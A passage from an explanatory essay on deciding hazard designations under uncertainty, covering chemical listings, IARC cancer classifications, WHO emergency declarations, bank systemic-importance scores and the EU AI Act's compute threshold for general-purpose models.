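The Stockholm Convention is a treaty against persistent organic pollutants, long-lived toxic chemicals that cross borders and build up in living things. Any member government can propose a chemical. A committee of 31 experts then checks the proposal against the treaty's *Annex D Information Requirements and Screening Criteria*, which includes numerical tests but also allows other kinds of evidence.

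| Property | Numerical test | Other evidence that can serve |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Half-life above 2 months in water, or above 6 months in soil or sediment | Evidence that the chemical is otherwise persistent enough |
| Bioaccumulation | Concentration in aquatic species more than 5,000 times that in the water; without such data, log Kow above 5 | High accumulation in other species, high toxicity, or monitoring of living things |
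| Long-range transport | Half-life in air above 2 days, for chemicals that travel significantly by air | Worrying levels far from the source, or monitoring data or models that point to long-range transport |
| Adverse effects | None | Evidence of harm, or toxicity data that indicate potential damage |

Log Kow measures how a chemical divides between water and octanol, an alcohol that chemists use as a stand-in for body fat. A value of 5 means the chemical's concentration is 100,000 times higher in the octanol than in the water. The test for air is a rough measure of how far a chemical can travel. In a steady wind of 20 kilometres an hour, a chemical with a half-life of two days would travel nearly 1,000 kilometres before half of it had broken down.

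These tests assess hazard, but meeting them is not enough to put a chemical on the list. The committee next prepares a risk profile, which covers how much of the chemical is produced and released, what monitoring has found, and how people and wildlife are exposed. Under Article 8 of the treaty (text on InforMEA), the committee must decide whether the chemical's long-range transport is likely to lead to significant harm "such that global action is warranted". If so, a lack of full scientific certainty cannot stop the proposal. The committee then considers possible control measures and their costs before the member governments vote.

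The Convention therefore relies on hazard to start the procedure and on a judgement about likely harm to continue it. It does not require a numerical probability, and its clause on uncertainty prevents a government from blocking a proposal merely because doubt remains. The extra stages are reasonable because a listing can commit countries around the world to ending production.

### How IARC combines evidence

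IARC imposes no measures, so it can concentrate on whether an agent causes cancer. An agent can be a chemical, a virus, a type of radiation or an occupation such as painting. A working group of outside experts examines three kinds of evidence.

Evidence from human studies is "sufficient" when the experts can rule out, with reasonable confidence, chance, bias and confounding, in which another factor, such as smoking, explains the link. It is "limited" when a causal link is credible but those explanations remain possible. Evidence from animals is usually sufficient when an agent causes malignant tumours in two species, or in two independent studies of one species. Mechanistic evidence concerns how an agent acts on the body, for example by damaging DNA. The experts then combine the three kinds of evidence.

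| Group | Usual route into the group | Agents, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1: carcinogenic | Sufficient human evidence; or sufficient animal evidence plus strong mechanistic evidence in exposed people | 135 |
| 2A: probably carcinogenic | Two of these, at least one involving exposed people or human cells or tissues: limited human evidence, sufficient animal evidence, strong mechanistic evidence | 98 |
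| 2B: possibly carcinogenic | One of those three | 329 |
| 3: not classifiable | Agents that fit no other group | 498 |

The counts come from ChemRadar's *Update the IARC Carcinogen List to the July 2026 Latest Version!* (2026).

Suppose a solvent causes malignant tumours in rats and mice, and nobody has studied cancer in the people who use it. IARC would normally put it in Group 2B. Strong evidence that it damages DNA in human cells would move it to Group 2A, and strong evidence of the same damage in exposed workers could move it to Group 1. IARC can therefore classify a substance as a human carcinogen before anyone has linked it to a human cancer.

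Mechanistic evidence can also count against a listing. If the solvent caused tumours only through a process that does not operate in humans, and there was no other evidence that it caused cancer, it would go into Group 3. Many agents are in that group because they have been studied too little, so being in it does not mean an agent is safe.

In practice, classification in Group 1, the top group, still depends heavily on evidence from people who have already been exposed. IARC (2026) reports that 24 agents have entered Group 1 since it re-evaluated the whole group in 2008–2009. For most of them, key evidence came from studies of cancer or its mechanisms in people exposed at work or through the environment. A regulator who wants to act before there are victims will mostly have to rely on classifications in Groups 2A and 2B, where the evidence is weaker.

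IARC's labels do not give the probability, p, that the error-cost rule needs. IARC states that "probably" and "possibly" have no quantitative significance, though "probably" indicates stronger evidence. Even if we knew the exact probability that an agent can cause cancer, we would not know how many cancers it will cause at the doses people receive.

### Lead in petrol and titanium dioxide in powder

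Courts have both accepted and refused evidence of this kind. In the classic American case accepting it, *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld limits on lead in petrol by five votes to four. The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) control fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger the public health". Everyone agreed that lead was toxic and that cars put about 90% of the lead in the air. But EPA could not isolate the harm that petrol did, because people also take in lead from food, and some children from old paint, and nobody can tell where lead in the blood came from.

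The manufacturers argued that EPA had to prove actual harm, or at least show that harm was probable. The D.C. Circuit rejected both readings. It reasoned that a hurricane can endanger a town and still miss it, and that a law against danger would achieve little if officials could act only after the damage was done. The court also declined to set a fixed probability for danger, writing that the risk needed to justify regulation is "inversely proportional to the harm to be avoided".

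That is close to the error-cost rule. When B is much larger than C, the threshold is approximately C / B. For example, raising B from 99 to 199 while C stays at 1 lowers the threshold from 1% to 0.5%, so doubling the harm prevented roughly halves the probability required. The court's phrase leaves out C, but the court did consider C in its reasoning. It noted with approval that EPA had ordered a gradual reduction over five years rather than an immediate end to leaded petrol.

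The same Act set a much higher threshold for national air standards. EPA could list a pollutant only after finding an actual "adverse effect" on health or welfare. The court thought the higher threshold reasonable because listing a pollutant forced every state to clean up its air on a fixed timetable, with health taking precedence over cost. In 1977 Congress dropped this threshold and rewrote the Act's main health provisions to cover pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" the public.

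In *Ethyl*, EPA relied on more than hazard. It found a "significant" risk to city children and had evidence of how they were exposed. The decision therefore supports acting without proof of harm, but not ignoring exposure.

In 2016, France proposed that the EU classify titanium dioxide, a white pigment in paints, medicines, foods and toys, as a presumed carcinogen when inhaled. The European Chemicals Agency's scientific committee supported a weaker label, and in 2019 the Commission classified certain fine powders of the pigment as suspected carcinogens. Manufacturers and users sued, and European judges rejected the evidence.

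The case against titanium dioxide depended largely on one study, in which rats developed lung tumours after inhaling the dust. Very large amounts of almost any dust can overwhelm the lungs' ability to clear themselves, and the resulting inflammation can cause tumours. The study was good evidence against titanium dioxide only if the rats' lungs were not too overloaded. The committee used the density of individual particles to calculate how much space the dust took up. But the tiniest particles clump together, and the gaps between them make the clumps less dense. If a clump is half as dense as a solid particle, the same weight of dust fills twice the space, so the committee may have underestimated how overloaded the lungs were.

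The General Court annulled the classification in 2022, and the Court of Justice upheld the annulment on 1 August 2025. According to its press release, *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (2025), the General Court had gone too far by deciding for itself which density was appropriate, since that was a scientific question. But the annulment stood because the committee had failed to consider every factor relevant to the study.

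The defect was in the committee's reasoning, as it had been in FSOC's reasoning about MetLife. The ruling means that a body that relies heavily on one study must deal with known reasons to doubt that study. It does not establish that titanium dioxide is safe or raise the threshold for listing a carcinogen.

The General Court had also held that the powder lacked an "intrinsic property" of causing cancer, because the tumours came from the build-up of dust and not from the chemical itself. Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, an adviser to the Court of Justice, disagreed and thought that a hazard could arise from a substance's physical form. The Court of Justice did not decide the point. Ćapeta's view would let regulators list a substance for what it does in one form, while under the General Court's view the hazard rules may not cover a danger that appears only when enough dust collects in the lungs.

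### Does precaution forbid everything?

Philosophers have asked whether a rule can be coherent if it requires action against a hazard without an estimate of its probability. Neil Manson's *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002) divides any such rule into three parts: how bad the damage would be, how much must be known about it, and what remedy follows. If the possibility of a catastrophe is enough to trigger the rule, it can justify anything. The rule would require deep cuts in emissions because a climate disaster is possible, but it would also forbid those cuts because they could conceivably cause an economic collapse and then a nuclear war.

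The chemical procedures mostly avoid this problem because they require empirical evidence, such as a measured half-life or tumours in animals. Manson's objection is stronger against the "as yet unknown" effects that ECHA counted in support of the HFPO-DA listing, since any little-studied chemical might have such effects.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing, because precautions have risks of their own. A country that rejects nuclear power may burn more coal, and a regulator that delays a drug to look for side effects leaves patients untreated. Sunstein thinks people find the principle workable only because they notice some of these risks and overlook others.

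Replacing a hazardous chemical can introduce another hazard. HFPO-DA replaced PFOA and ended up on the same EU list. Thomas McGarity's *MTBE* describes how American refiners replaced lead with MTBE, an additive that was cheap and reduced smog. But underground fuel tanks leaked, and before 2000 MTBE from tens of thousands of them had polluted groundwater. The leaks reduced the benefit of removing lead, but they do not show that removing it was a mistake. The Clean Air Act already required EPA, before banning an additive, to find that the likely replacement would not endanger the public to the same or a greater degree, but the value of that check depends on how well people understand the replacement.

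Daniel Steel turns a check of this kind into a general requirement in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). A precaution must be consistent, meaning that the rule recommending it must not also forbid it. Steel's principle does not depend on probabilities, but they make it easier to illustrate. Suppose a regulator bans any additive with at least a 1% chance of causing widespread poisoning. The existing additive has a 40% chance, its only replacement has a 2% chance, and the country needs at least one of them. The rule forbids every option, as Sunstein feared. Raising the threshold to 10% would ban the existing additive and permit the replacement. Steel would also have the regulator choose the least costly consistent precaution.

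This answers the objection that precaution is always self-defeating, but it means the regulator has to examine the alternatives as well as the suspect substance. A list based on one substance's properties does not require that.

In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), Stephen Gardiner responds by limiting precaution to the cases where he would allow maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Two of his conditions are that the outcomes be realistic, which excludes Manson's more fanciful catastrophes, and that people have little to lose by being cautious. A persistent chemical that might contaminate drinking water could qualify if its only use were in a pan coating with a safe substitute. It would not qualify if it were used in a heart valve that has no substitute, because patients would have a great deal to lose.

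Sunstein is less opposed to this position than his objection suggests, since he accepts special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Hazard lists usually leave out Gardiner's condition that there be little to lose. A designation easily meets that condition if it only creates a duty to inform customers. If it leads to a ban, someone has to ask what people would give up, and REACH postpones much of that question until a company applies for an authorisation.

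### Processed meat beside tobacco

In October 2015 IARC put processed meat, such as bacon and sausages, in Group 1, which also includes tobacco smoking and asbestos. Critics complained that a list like this alarms people without informing them. Euronews (2015) reported one group's objection that IARC had already linked sunshine, wine, coffee and night work with cancer.

IARC replied that its groups rank the strength of the evidence, not the size of the danger. WHO's question-and-answer page *Cancer* (2015) reports that eating 50 grams of processed meat every day raises the risk of colorectal cancer by about 18%. That would raise a lifetime risk of 5% to 5.9%, or nine extra cases per 1,000 people. The page also attributes about 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide to diets high in processed meat, compared with about a million to tobacco. Bernard Stewart, who chaired the working group on meat,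 said in Newsweek's *Two Numbers* (2015) that smoking a pack a day over a lifetime raises the risk of lung cancer 50-fold, while the worst estimates for meat rarely exceed a twofold increase.

The reply is correct, and in 2019 IARC changed the title of its series from the evaluation of "carcinogenic risks" to the identification of "carcinogenic hazards". But a label that needs a page of explanation will mislead many people who see only the label. It can also mislead officials who use the groups to set priorities. IARC put red meat in Group 2A, one step below processed meat, because the human evidence was limited. Yet the WHO page estimates that diets high in red meat would account for 50,000 deaths a year if the link is causal, more than its figure for processed meat. If the chance of a causal link is above 68%, red meat is expected to cause more deaths than processed meat. IARC attaches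 no number to "probably", so officials can't tell from the classification which meat deserves attention first.

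## The view that authorities should declare early and withdraw later

Supporters of early declaration think authorities can act on much weaker evidence when they expect to withdraw the designation later. When the World Health Organization (WHO) declares a disease outbreak an international emergency, it expects to lift the declaration later, whereas a chemical usually stays on a hazard list once regulators have put it there.

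Supporters argue that authorities can withdraw a mistaken declaration but can't undo the effects of a late one. If infections double every two weeks, an authority that waits six weeks for better data will face eight times as many. If it declares at once and turns out to be wrong, it can end the declaration, and most of the burden should end too.

Suppose a needless declaration costs 1 unit a month and a justified one saves 97 units. If officials withdraw the needless declaration after three months, C is 3 and the threshold under the error-cost rule is 3/100, or 3%. If they leave it in place for ten years, C is 120 and the threshold is about 55%. The argument for declaring early therefore depends on how quickly officials withdraw mistaken declarations, and on whether the costs stop when they do.

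### From a cluster of cases to an emergency

The International Health Regulations, which governments rewrote in 2005 after the SARS outbreak, bind nearly every country. They set a low threshold for reporting an event to WHO and a higher one for declaring an emergency.

National officials who learn of a worrying event use a decision chart in Annex 2 of the Regulations, which asks four questions:

1. Is the impact on public health serious?
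2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two questions is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. A cluster of deaths from an unidentified pneumonia is both serious and unusual, so a government has to report it even without any sign that it has crossed a border. For a few diseases, such as smallpox and SARS, governments must report even a single case. WHO can also follow up reports from other sources, and the government concerned then has 24 hours to give a first reply.

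WHO's Director-General decides whether an event is a "public health emergency of international concern". The event must be extraordinary, pose a health risk to other countries through international spread, and potentially require a coordinated international response. The definition sets no numerical thresholds, and the word "potentially" means the Director-General does not have to show that coordination will be necessary.

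The Director-General first consults the affected government, but if they can't agree within 48 hours, the procedure goes ahead anyway. An Emergency Committee of outside experts, whom the Director-General selects for the event, advises on whether there is an emergency and what countries should do. The affected government may address the committee but can't postpone its meeting. The Director-General makes the final decision.

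Once there is an emergency, the Director-General issues temporary recommendations, such as screening departing passengers for fever. These are not binding and expire after three months unless the Director-General renews them. The emergency itself has no expiry date, but in practice the three-month limit makes WHO review the evidence regularly. During the mpox emergency that began in August 2024, WHO updated its recommendations in November, February and June, according to its *Mpox IHR Emergency Committee 2024*.

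Governments added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", through the World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies* (2024). WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) gives the definition and the date on which it took effect for most countries, 19 September 2025. The emergency must come from a communicable disease and meet four conditions:

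- It has spread widely to and within several countries.
- It is exceeding the capacity of their health systems.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption.
- It requires rapid international action involving whole governments and societies.

A high risk is enough to meet the first three criteria, so WHO can declare the new level, a pandemic emergency, before a pandemic has begun. Eleven countries, including the United States, rejected the 2024 amendments. WHO has not yet declared a pandemic emergency. It declared no new ordinary emergencies in 2025 and one in 2026, for Ebola.

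### What WHO knew on the day

WHO has declared emergencies on very different amounts of evidence.

| Emergency | Known on the day | Main uncertainty | Committee's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza, 25 April 2009 | About 25 confirmed cases in Mexico and the United States; hundreds of pneumonia cases and about 60 deaths in Mexico City | How deadly the virus was | In favour |
| Ebola in West Africa, 8 August 2014 | 1,711 confirmed, probable and suspected cases and 932 deaths in four countries | How many cases nobody had reported | Unanimously in favour |
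| Zika, 1 February 2016 | More than 4,000 suspected cases in Brazil of microcephaly (an abnormally small head at birth), about 270 of them confirmed | Whether the Zika virus was the cause | In favour |
| COVID-19, 30 January 2020 | About 7,800 confirmed cases in 19 countries and 170 deaths | How deadly the virus was and how easily it spread | In favour, after a split a week earlier |
| Mpox, 23 July 2022 | More than 16,000 cases in 75 countries and five deaths | Whether it would spread beyond the groups already affected | Nine against, six in favour |

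WHO moved quickly against H1N1 because it was a new influenza virus already spreading between people in two countries. When the pandemic proved milder than many had feared, critics accused WHO of exaggerating the danger, and some suspected that vaccine makers had influenced it. A review committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine, reported in 2011 that it had found no evidence of wrongdoing. But it faulted WHO for lacking a consistent way to describe the pandemic's severity and for keeping the names of the Emergency Committee's members secret during the emergency. The Regulations now require WHO to publish the committee's composition.

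WHO declared an emergency over Ebola in August 2014, although it had known about the West African outbreak since March and the aid group Médecins Sans Frontières was calling it out of control by June. In 2015, an independent panel chaired by Barbara Stocking concluded that the delay was significant and unjustifiable. More than 11,000 people died. Nobody can say how many of them an earlier declaration would have saved, because the response also lacked staff, money and the trust of local communities. But WHO already had proof that Ebola was dangerous, including hundreds of deaths by August, and the panel criticized it for not acting on much earlier warnings.

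The Zika decision is the clearest example of declaring before the cause is known. Doctors in Brazil were seeing far more babies with microcephaly than usual, and French Polynesia had seen a similar cluster after its own Zika outbreak. The Emergency Committee strongly suspected the virus but had no proof. WHO therefore declared the cluster of birth defects and nerve disorders to be the emergency, rather than Zika itself, and called for research into the link. The declaration helped to get that research done, and in April 2016 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention concluded that the virus did cause microcephaly.

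The committee on COVID-19 first met on 22 and 23 January 2020, when China had reported 557 cases, and its members could not agree. Some thought it was too early to declare an emergency, and some disliked having only a yes-or-no choice. By the declaration on 30 January, confirmed cases had risen about fourteenfold, though part of the increase came from testing catching up with existing infections. A later independent panel, led by Ellen Johnson Sirleaf and Helen Clark, judged that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by the first meeting. It also found that many governments did little in February, so the week's delay in declaring may have mattered less than their inaction afterwards.

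The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared mpox an emergency against the advice of most of the committee. The committee had also advised against an emergency in June, when there were about 3,000 cases, and by the time of his declaration a month later there were five times as many. Opponents pointed out that few people had died and that most cases were still among men who have sex with men. Supporters thought there was still time to stop the virus from establishing itself in new countries. The two sides disagreed mostly about whether these facts amounted to an emergency, and more data might not have settled that.

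### Ebola in 2026

WHO acted fastest in May 2026. On 15 May, laboratories confirmed that Bundibugyo virus, a rare cause of Ebola disease, was spreading in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Two days later, WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) announced an emergency. Anderson (2026), in the Health Policy Watch article *WHO*, reports that this was the first time a Director-General had declared an emergency before convening the emergency committee. The committee met on 19 May and agreed with the decision.

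At the time there were eight confirmed cases in the Congolese province of Ituri, along with 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. Two travellers from the country had also tested positive in Kampala, Uganda's capital, with no apparent link to each other. WHO acknowledged "significant uncertainties" about the true number of infections. Eight of the first 13 samples had been positive. At that rate, about 150 of the suspected cases would have been real. Thirteen samples are far too few for a reliable estimate, but they suggested that the confirmed count was much too low.

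The outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo then grew to 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths by 17 November, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). By contrast, WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) records no new cases in Uganda between 16 July and the meeting in August.

Judging by the numbers, the decision to declare was right, but a declaration can do little by itself. Anderson reports that WHO staff thought the virus had been spreading for about two months before anyone identified it. The usual Ebola tests were designed for a different species of the virus and missed this one. Samples had to travel 1,700 kilometres to the only laboratory in the country that could detect it, and fighting had driven health workers from their posts. There was also no approved vaccine. A lower threshold of evidence saves time only after someone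 has found the danger, and the delay in Ituri came before that.

### How long emergencies last

Supporters of early declaration rely on authorities to withdraw. WHO's record partly bears them out.

| Emergency | Declared | Ended | Duration (nearest month, where ended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 25 April 2009 | 10 August 2010 | 16 months |
| Polio | 5 May 2014 | Still open in early 2026 | More than 11 years |
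| Ebola, West Africa | 8 August 2014 | 29 March 2016 | 20 months |
| Zika and microcephaly | 1 February 2016 | 18 November 2016 | 10 months |
| Ebola, eastern Congo | 17 July 2019 | 26 June 2020 | 11 months |
| COVID-19 | 30 January 2020 | 5 May 2023 | 39 months |
| Mpox | 23 July 2022 | 11 May 2023 | 10 months |
| Mpox, second emergency | 14 August 2024 | 5 September 2025 | 13 months |
| Ebola (Bundibugyo virus) | 17 May 2026 | Still open on 18 November 2026 | 6 months so far |

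WHO has ended seven of its nine emergencies. Those seven lasted a median of 13 months, and none was shorter than nine months. If a needless declaration also lasted 13 months instead of three, C in the earlier example would rise from 3 to 13. The threshold would roughly quadruple, from 3% to about 12%, but would still be low.

The comparison is imperfect because most of these emergencies lasted as long as they did for good reason. WHO has never ended one on the grounds that the danger was imaginary, so nobody knows how quickly it would do so. In the closest case, H1N1, WHO was already describing the pandemic's severity as moderate in June 2009 but kept the emergency going for another fourteen months. The virus was still causing serious illness around the world for much of that time, but the episode gives little reason to expect a quick withdrawal when a threat proves milder than feared.

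Authorities sometimes end an emergency while the danger continues. WHO ended the Zika emergency after researchers had established the link with microcephaly, because the disease now needed a long-term programme. The International Health Regulations allow WHO to issue "standing recommendations", which, as ASIL Insights (2024) explains, do not seem to require an emergency. WHO issued some for COVID-19 a few months after that emergency ended. Because officials can keep giving advice this way, they have less reason to prolong an emergency. They can also declare a new one, as they did for mpox in 2024, fifteen months after the first ended.

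Polio is the main exception. WHO declared an emergency in 2014 because the virus was spreading from countries where it persisted into countries that had eliminated it. Under the Regulations, temporary recommendations may not continue beyond the second annual World Health Assembly after the declaration, which, read literally, meant May 2015. WHO has kept renewing them, and it published a statement from the polio committee's forty-fourth meeting in 2026. Its COVID-19 recommendations also outlasted the limit. There is a case for keeping up the pressure until polio is eradicated, but an emergency that lasts more than a decade is closer to a permanent listing and should require stronger evidence than a temporary one.

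Some consequences also continue after a declaration ends. In 2009 several governments had vaccine contracts that took effect when WHO announced a pandemic, and ending the emergency could not recover the money. Officials also cannot undo a vaccination, which was part of the problem with the American swine flu programme of 1976. The argument for declaring early is strongest for measures that officials can stop, such as passenger screening and extra testing.

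### A yes-or-no alarm

Critics object that the committee can only declare an emergency or not declare one, while danger comes in degrees. A single threshold forces it to treat a regional Ebola outbreak and a global pandemic alike, and leaves it no formal way to issue a lesser warning. This may encourage members to wait for more certainty before declaring an emergency.

The error-cost rule supports the critics because it often justifies a milder measure on weaker evidence. In 2016, a review of the Regulations after the West African Ebola outbreak recommended an intermediate alert, and in January 2020 the COVID-19 committee asked WHO to explore one.

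When governments amended the Regulations in 2024, they rejected a proposed "early action alert" below a full emergency and instead added a level above a full emergency, called a pandemic emergency. PAHO (2024), WHO's regional office for the Americas, describes the new level as a way to trigger more effective international collaboration. It may help with that, but it doesn't help a committee that has enough evidence to warrant a warning but not enough to declare an emergency.

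WHO publishes graded risk assessments alongside its declarations. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) rated the risk from Bundibugyo virus as very high for the Democratic Republic of the Congo, high for Uganda and the surrounding region, and low for the rest of the world. A European health ministry could tell from these grades that it needed to do little more than prepare hospitals for an occasional sick traveller. But the grades get far less attention than the declaration, and temporary recommendations still depend on the yes-or-no decision.

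### Travel bans and the cost of reporting

A government that reports an outbreak may lose tourists and trade within days. The Stocking panel found that nearly a quarter of WHO's member states had imposed travel bans or other measures that WHO had not recommended during the West African Ebola outbreak. When South Africa reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, dozens of governments restricted travel from southern Africa. Officials elsewhere could reasonably conclude that it is safer to stay quiet about an outbreak and hope it dies out. If enough of them stay quiet, WHO gets its evidence later, and a low threshold for declaring an emergency is of little use.

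WHO usually replies that bans do more harm than good. In May 2026 it advised every country to keep its borders open, arguing that restrictions have "no basis in science" and push travellers towards unmonitored crossings. That argument is persuasive for Ebola in central Africa, where people can easily cross a land border on foot, but it goes too far as a general claim, since New Zealand kept COVID-19 out for long periods by closing its borders. The advice had limited effect. Anderson reports that the United States barred citizens of both affected countries.

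The Regulations restrain such measures only weakly. A country that refuses entry to travellers or goods, or delays them for more than 24 hours, must give WHO its reasons. If WHO had not recommended the measure, the country has 48 hours to report it. WHO can then ask the country to reconsider but can't penalise it. The 2024 amendments added only one thing to these rules, that the Director-General may help the countries concerned to consult each other.

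In amending the International Health Regulations, governments did more to reward countries for reporting outbreaks than to punish those that respond with bans. WHO must now work to remove barriers to vaccines, medicines and tests during an emergency. A new mechanism is meant to help poorer countries find money for surveillance, but it has no fund of its own. A health minister deciding whether to report a handful of strange deaths still can't be sure of getting help, and the country could start losing trade the same week.

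## The view that measurable thresholds should decide

The WHO's mpox committee disagreed over whether the same figures amounted to an emergency. Some regulators try to avoid such disagreements by setting a threshold in advance for a proxy, such as bank size or computing power, and listing whatever exceeds it.

With a measurable threshold, companies can work out whether they will be listed. The regulator can act quickly because it has to check a figure rather than forecast a disaster, and a company over the limit has little to lobby about or argue over in court. MetLife, by contrast, could dispute every step of FSOC's reasoning. A threshold can also operate when nobody has a usable estimate of the probability of harm, as is common with a new technology.

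A proxy can be wrong about many cases and still be useful. Suppose there are 100 AI models, 10 of them dangerous, and nobody can tell which. A limit on computing power catches 9 of the 10, along with 21 harmless models. A listed model then has a 30% chance of being dangerous (9 in 30), and an unlisted model has a chance of about 1.4% (1 in 70). If a needless listing does 1 unit of harm and a justified one prevents 9, the error-cost rule puts the threshold for listing at a 10% chance of danger. The regulator should therefore list every model above the limit and none below it, even though most of the listings are false alarms. The limit would no longer separate the models worth listing from the rest if eight of the 70 unlisted models were dangerous, because their chance of being dangerous would then also be above 10%.

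### How supervisors score banks

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes international standards for bank regulation, has used a score since 2011 to identify global systemically important banks. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, publishes the resulting list each year. The list usually includes about 30 banks, which must fund more of their business with shareholders' money so they can absorb larger losses.

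The score has five categories, each worth 20%. In each category, supervisors divide the bank's activity by the total for a worldwide sample of large banks and express the result in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. The figures below are for an invented bank.

| Category | What it covers | Share of the total | Basis points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Assets and other exposures | 2.0% | 200 |
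| Interconnectedness | Lending to and borrowing from other financial firms, and securities issued | 1.5% | 150 |
| Substitutability | Payments, safekeeping of assets and other services that rivals would struggle to take over | 1.0% | 100 |
| Complexity | Derivatives, hard-to-value assets and some other securities | 0.8% | 80 |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and debts in other countries | 1.7% | 170 |

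The bank's score is the average of the last column, 700 / 5 = 140. The cut-off is 130, so the bank goes on the list. A bank that scores from 130 to 229 must hold extra capital equal to 1% of its risk-weighted assets, and banks with higher scores must hold more. Supervisors can add a bank that scores below 130 if they think its score is too low for its importance, but the Committee expects them to do so only in exceptional cases.

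The score estimates how much damage a bank's failure would do (r, in the terms used for FSOC) and deliberately leaves out how likely the bank is to fail (q). The extra capital is meant to reduce q at the banks where r is highest, so being healthy does not give a bank grounds to object.

Banks can still manage their scores. If the bank in the table reduced its cross-border share from 1.7% to 1.1%, its score would fall to 128 and it would normally leave the list. A lasting reduction would be good, but the score has relied largely on year-end figures, and researchers have found banks shrinking some activities in the last weeks of the year and expanding them again afterwards. In 2024 the Committee proposed using full-year averages instead.

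The score is also relative, so if every bank in the sample doubled in size, no score would change. This keeps the list to a manageable length as the industry grows, but it also means the scores cannot show whether the banking system as a whole has become more dangerous.

### Technology suppliers

Financial regulators have begun to list companies outside finance for similar reasons. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets designate critical technology suppliers. They consider how much disruption a supplier's failure would cause, how important its financial customers are, whether those customers use it for critical functions, and how easily they could switch. The authorities first apply numerical tests, using the registers of technology contracts that financial firms must keep. They published their first list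 in November 2025. Its 19 suppliers included the largest cloud companies as well as data, telecoms and consulting firms.

The UK followed in July 2026. According to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026), the Treasury chose units of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as the first "critical third parties", and oversight began on 13 July. The regulators' stated reason was that so many firms depend on these services that one disruption could affect several firms or markets at once. They did not base the listing on any past failure. The four companies must manage risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents, but the oversight covers only the services they provide to UK financial firms.

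Dependence on a supplier can justify listing it even when it is very reliable. Suppose 100 banks each run their own computers, which fail independently on one day a year. Together the banks lose 100 bank-days a year, but rarely more than a few on the same day. If all 100 move to a cloud company that fails on one day in five years, they lose an average of only 20 bank-days a year. But each failure stops all 100 banks at once, so customers can't get round the problem by using a different bank.

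The UK rules leave more to judgement than the bank score does. The Treasury decides, generally on the regulators' recommendation, without relying on any single number. But regulators can observe who depends on whom before anything goes wrong, so the evidence is much firmer than a forecast of a crisis.

### The EU's threshold for AI models

A new AI model has no customers until its developer releases it, so regulators can't test how much customers depend on it before then. The EU's AI Act relies first on the amount of computation used to train the model, which the developer knows during training and usually before it.

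The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 52*). The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through the products and services built on the models. Because foreseeable effects are enough, a risk can meet this definition before it causes any harm.

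High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the EU AI Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps.

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that a model will cross it. Because developers have to reserve computing power long in advance, the Commission expects them to make an estimate before a large training run begins. A model can therefore fall under the rules before it is finished.

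The developer may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, for instance that it is less capable than the most advanced models. The developer's extra duties begin when the model crosses the threshold, and they and the classification remain in place unless the Commission accepts the argument. The Commission therefore needs only a number to classify a model, and the developer bears the burden of proving that the classification should be removed. Sweden's 1973 chemicals law divided the burden of proof in much the same way.

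Safeguards generally do not help a developer argue against designation. The European Commission holds that they may make a systemic risk acceptable without removing it. Chemical regulators treat hazards similarly, since a model that refuses dangerous requests can still have dangerous capabilities.

The Commission can also designate a model, whether or not it crosses the threshold, if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The criteria, listed in Annex XIII of the Act, include the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), the training data, the results of capability evaluations, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and its reach. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This user count is a second proxy, and a model trained with little computing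 power could reach it.

Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, a scientific panel of outside experts can prompt a decision by sending a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The panel needs only "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for classification. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority of the panel's members to support an alert, or 31 votes on a panel of 60. The AI Office can first ask for more information. Once it has a complete alert, it has two weeks to act or close the matter.

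Suspicion is a low standard, but an alert does not by itself designate the model as a systemic risk. It allows the Commission to demand documents, run its own evaluation or request corrective measures.

A developer whose model the Commission has designated by decision can ask for reassessment after six months, and again six months after each refusal. The developer must give objective, detailed and new reasons, and the Commission may decline to reassess. Unlike WHO's temporary recommendations, an AI designation has no expiry date, so a mistaken one could last a long time if the developer cannot persuade the Commission to end it.

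### Working out a model's training compute

Developers can estimate training compute from a model's design with a simple rule:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. For each token, the computer needs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, because it multiplies a number by the parameter and adds the result to a total. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

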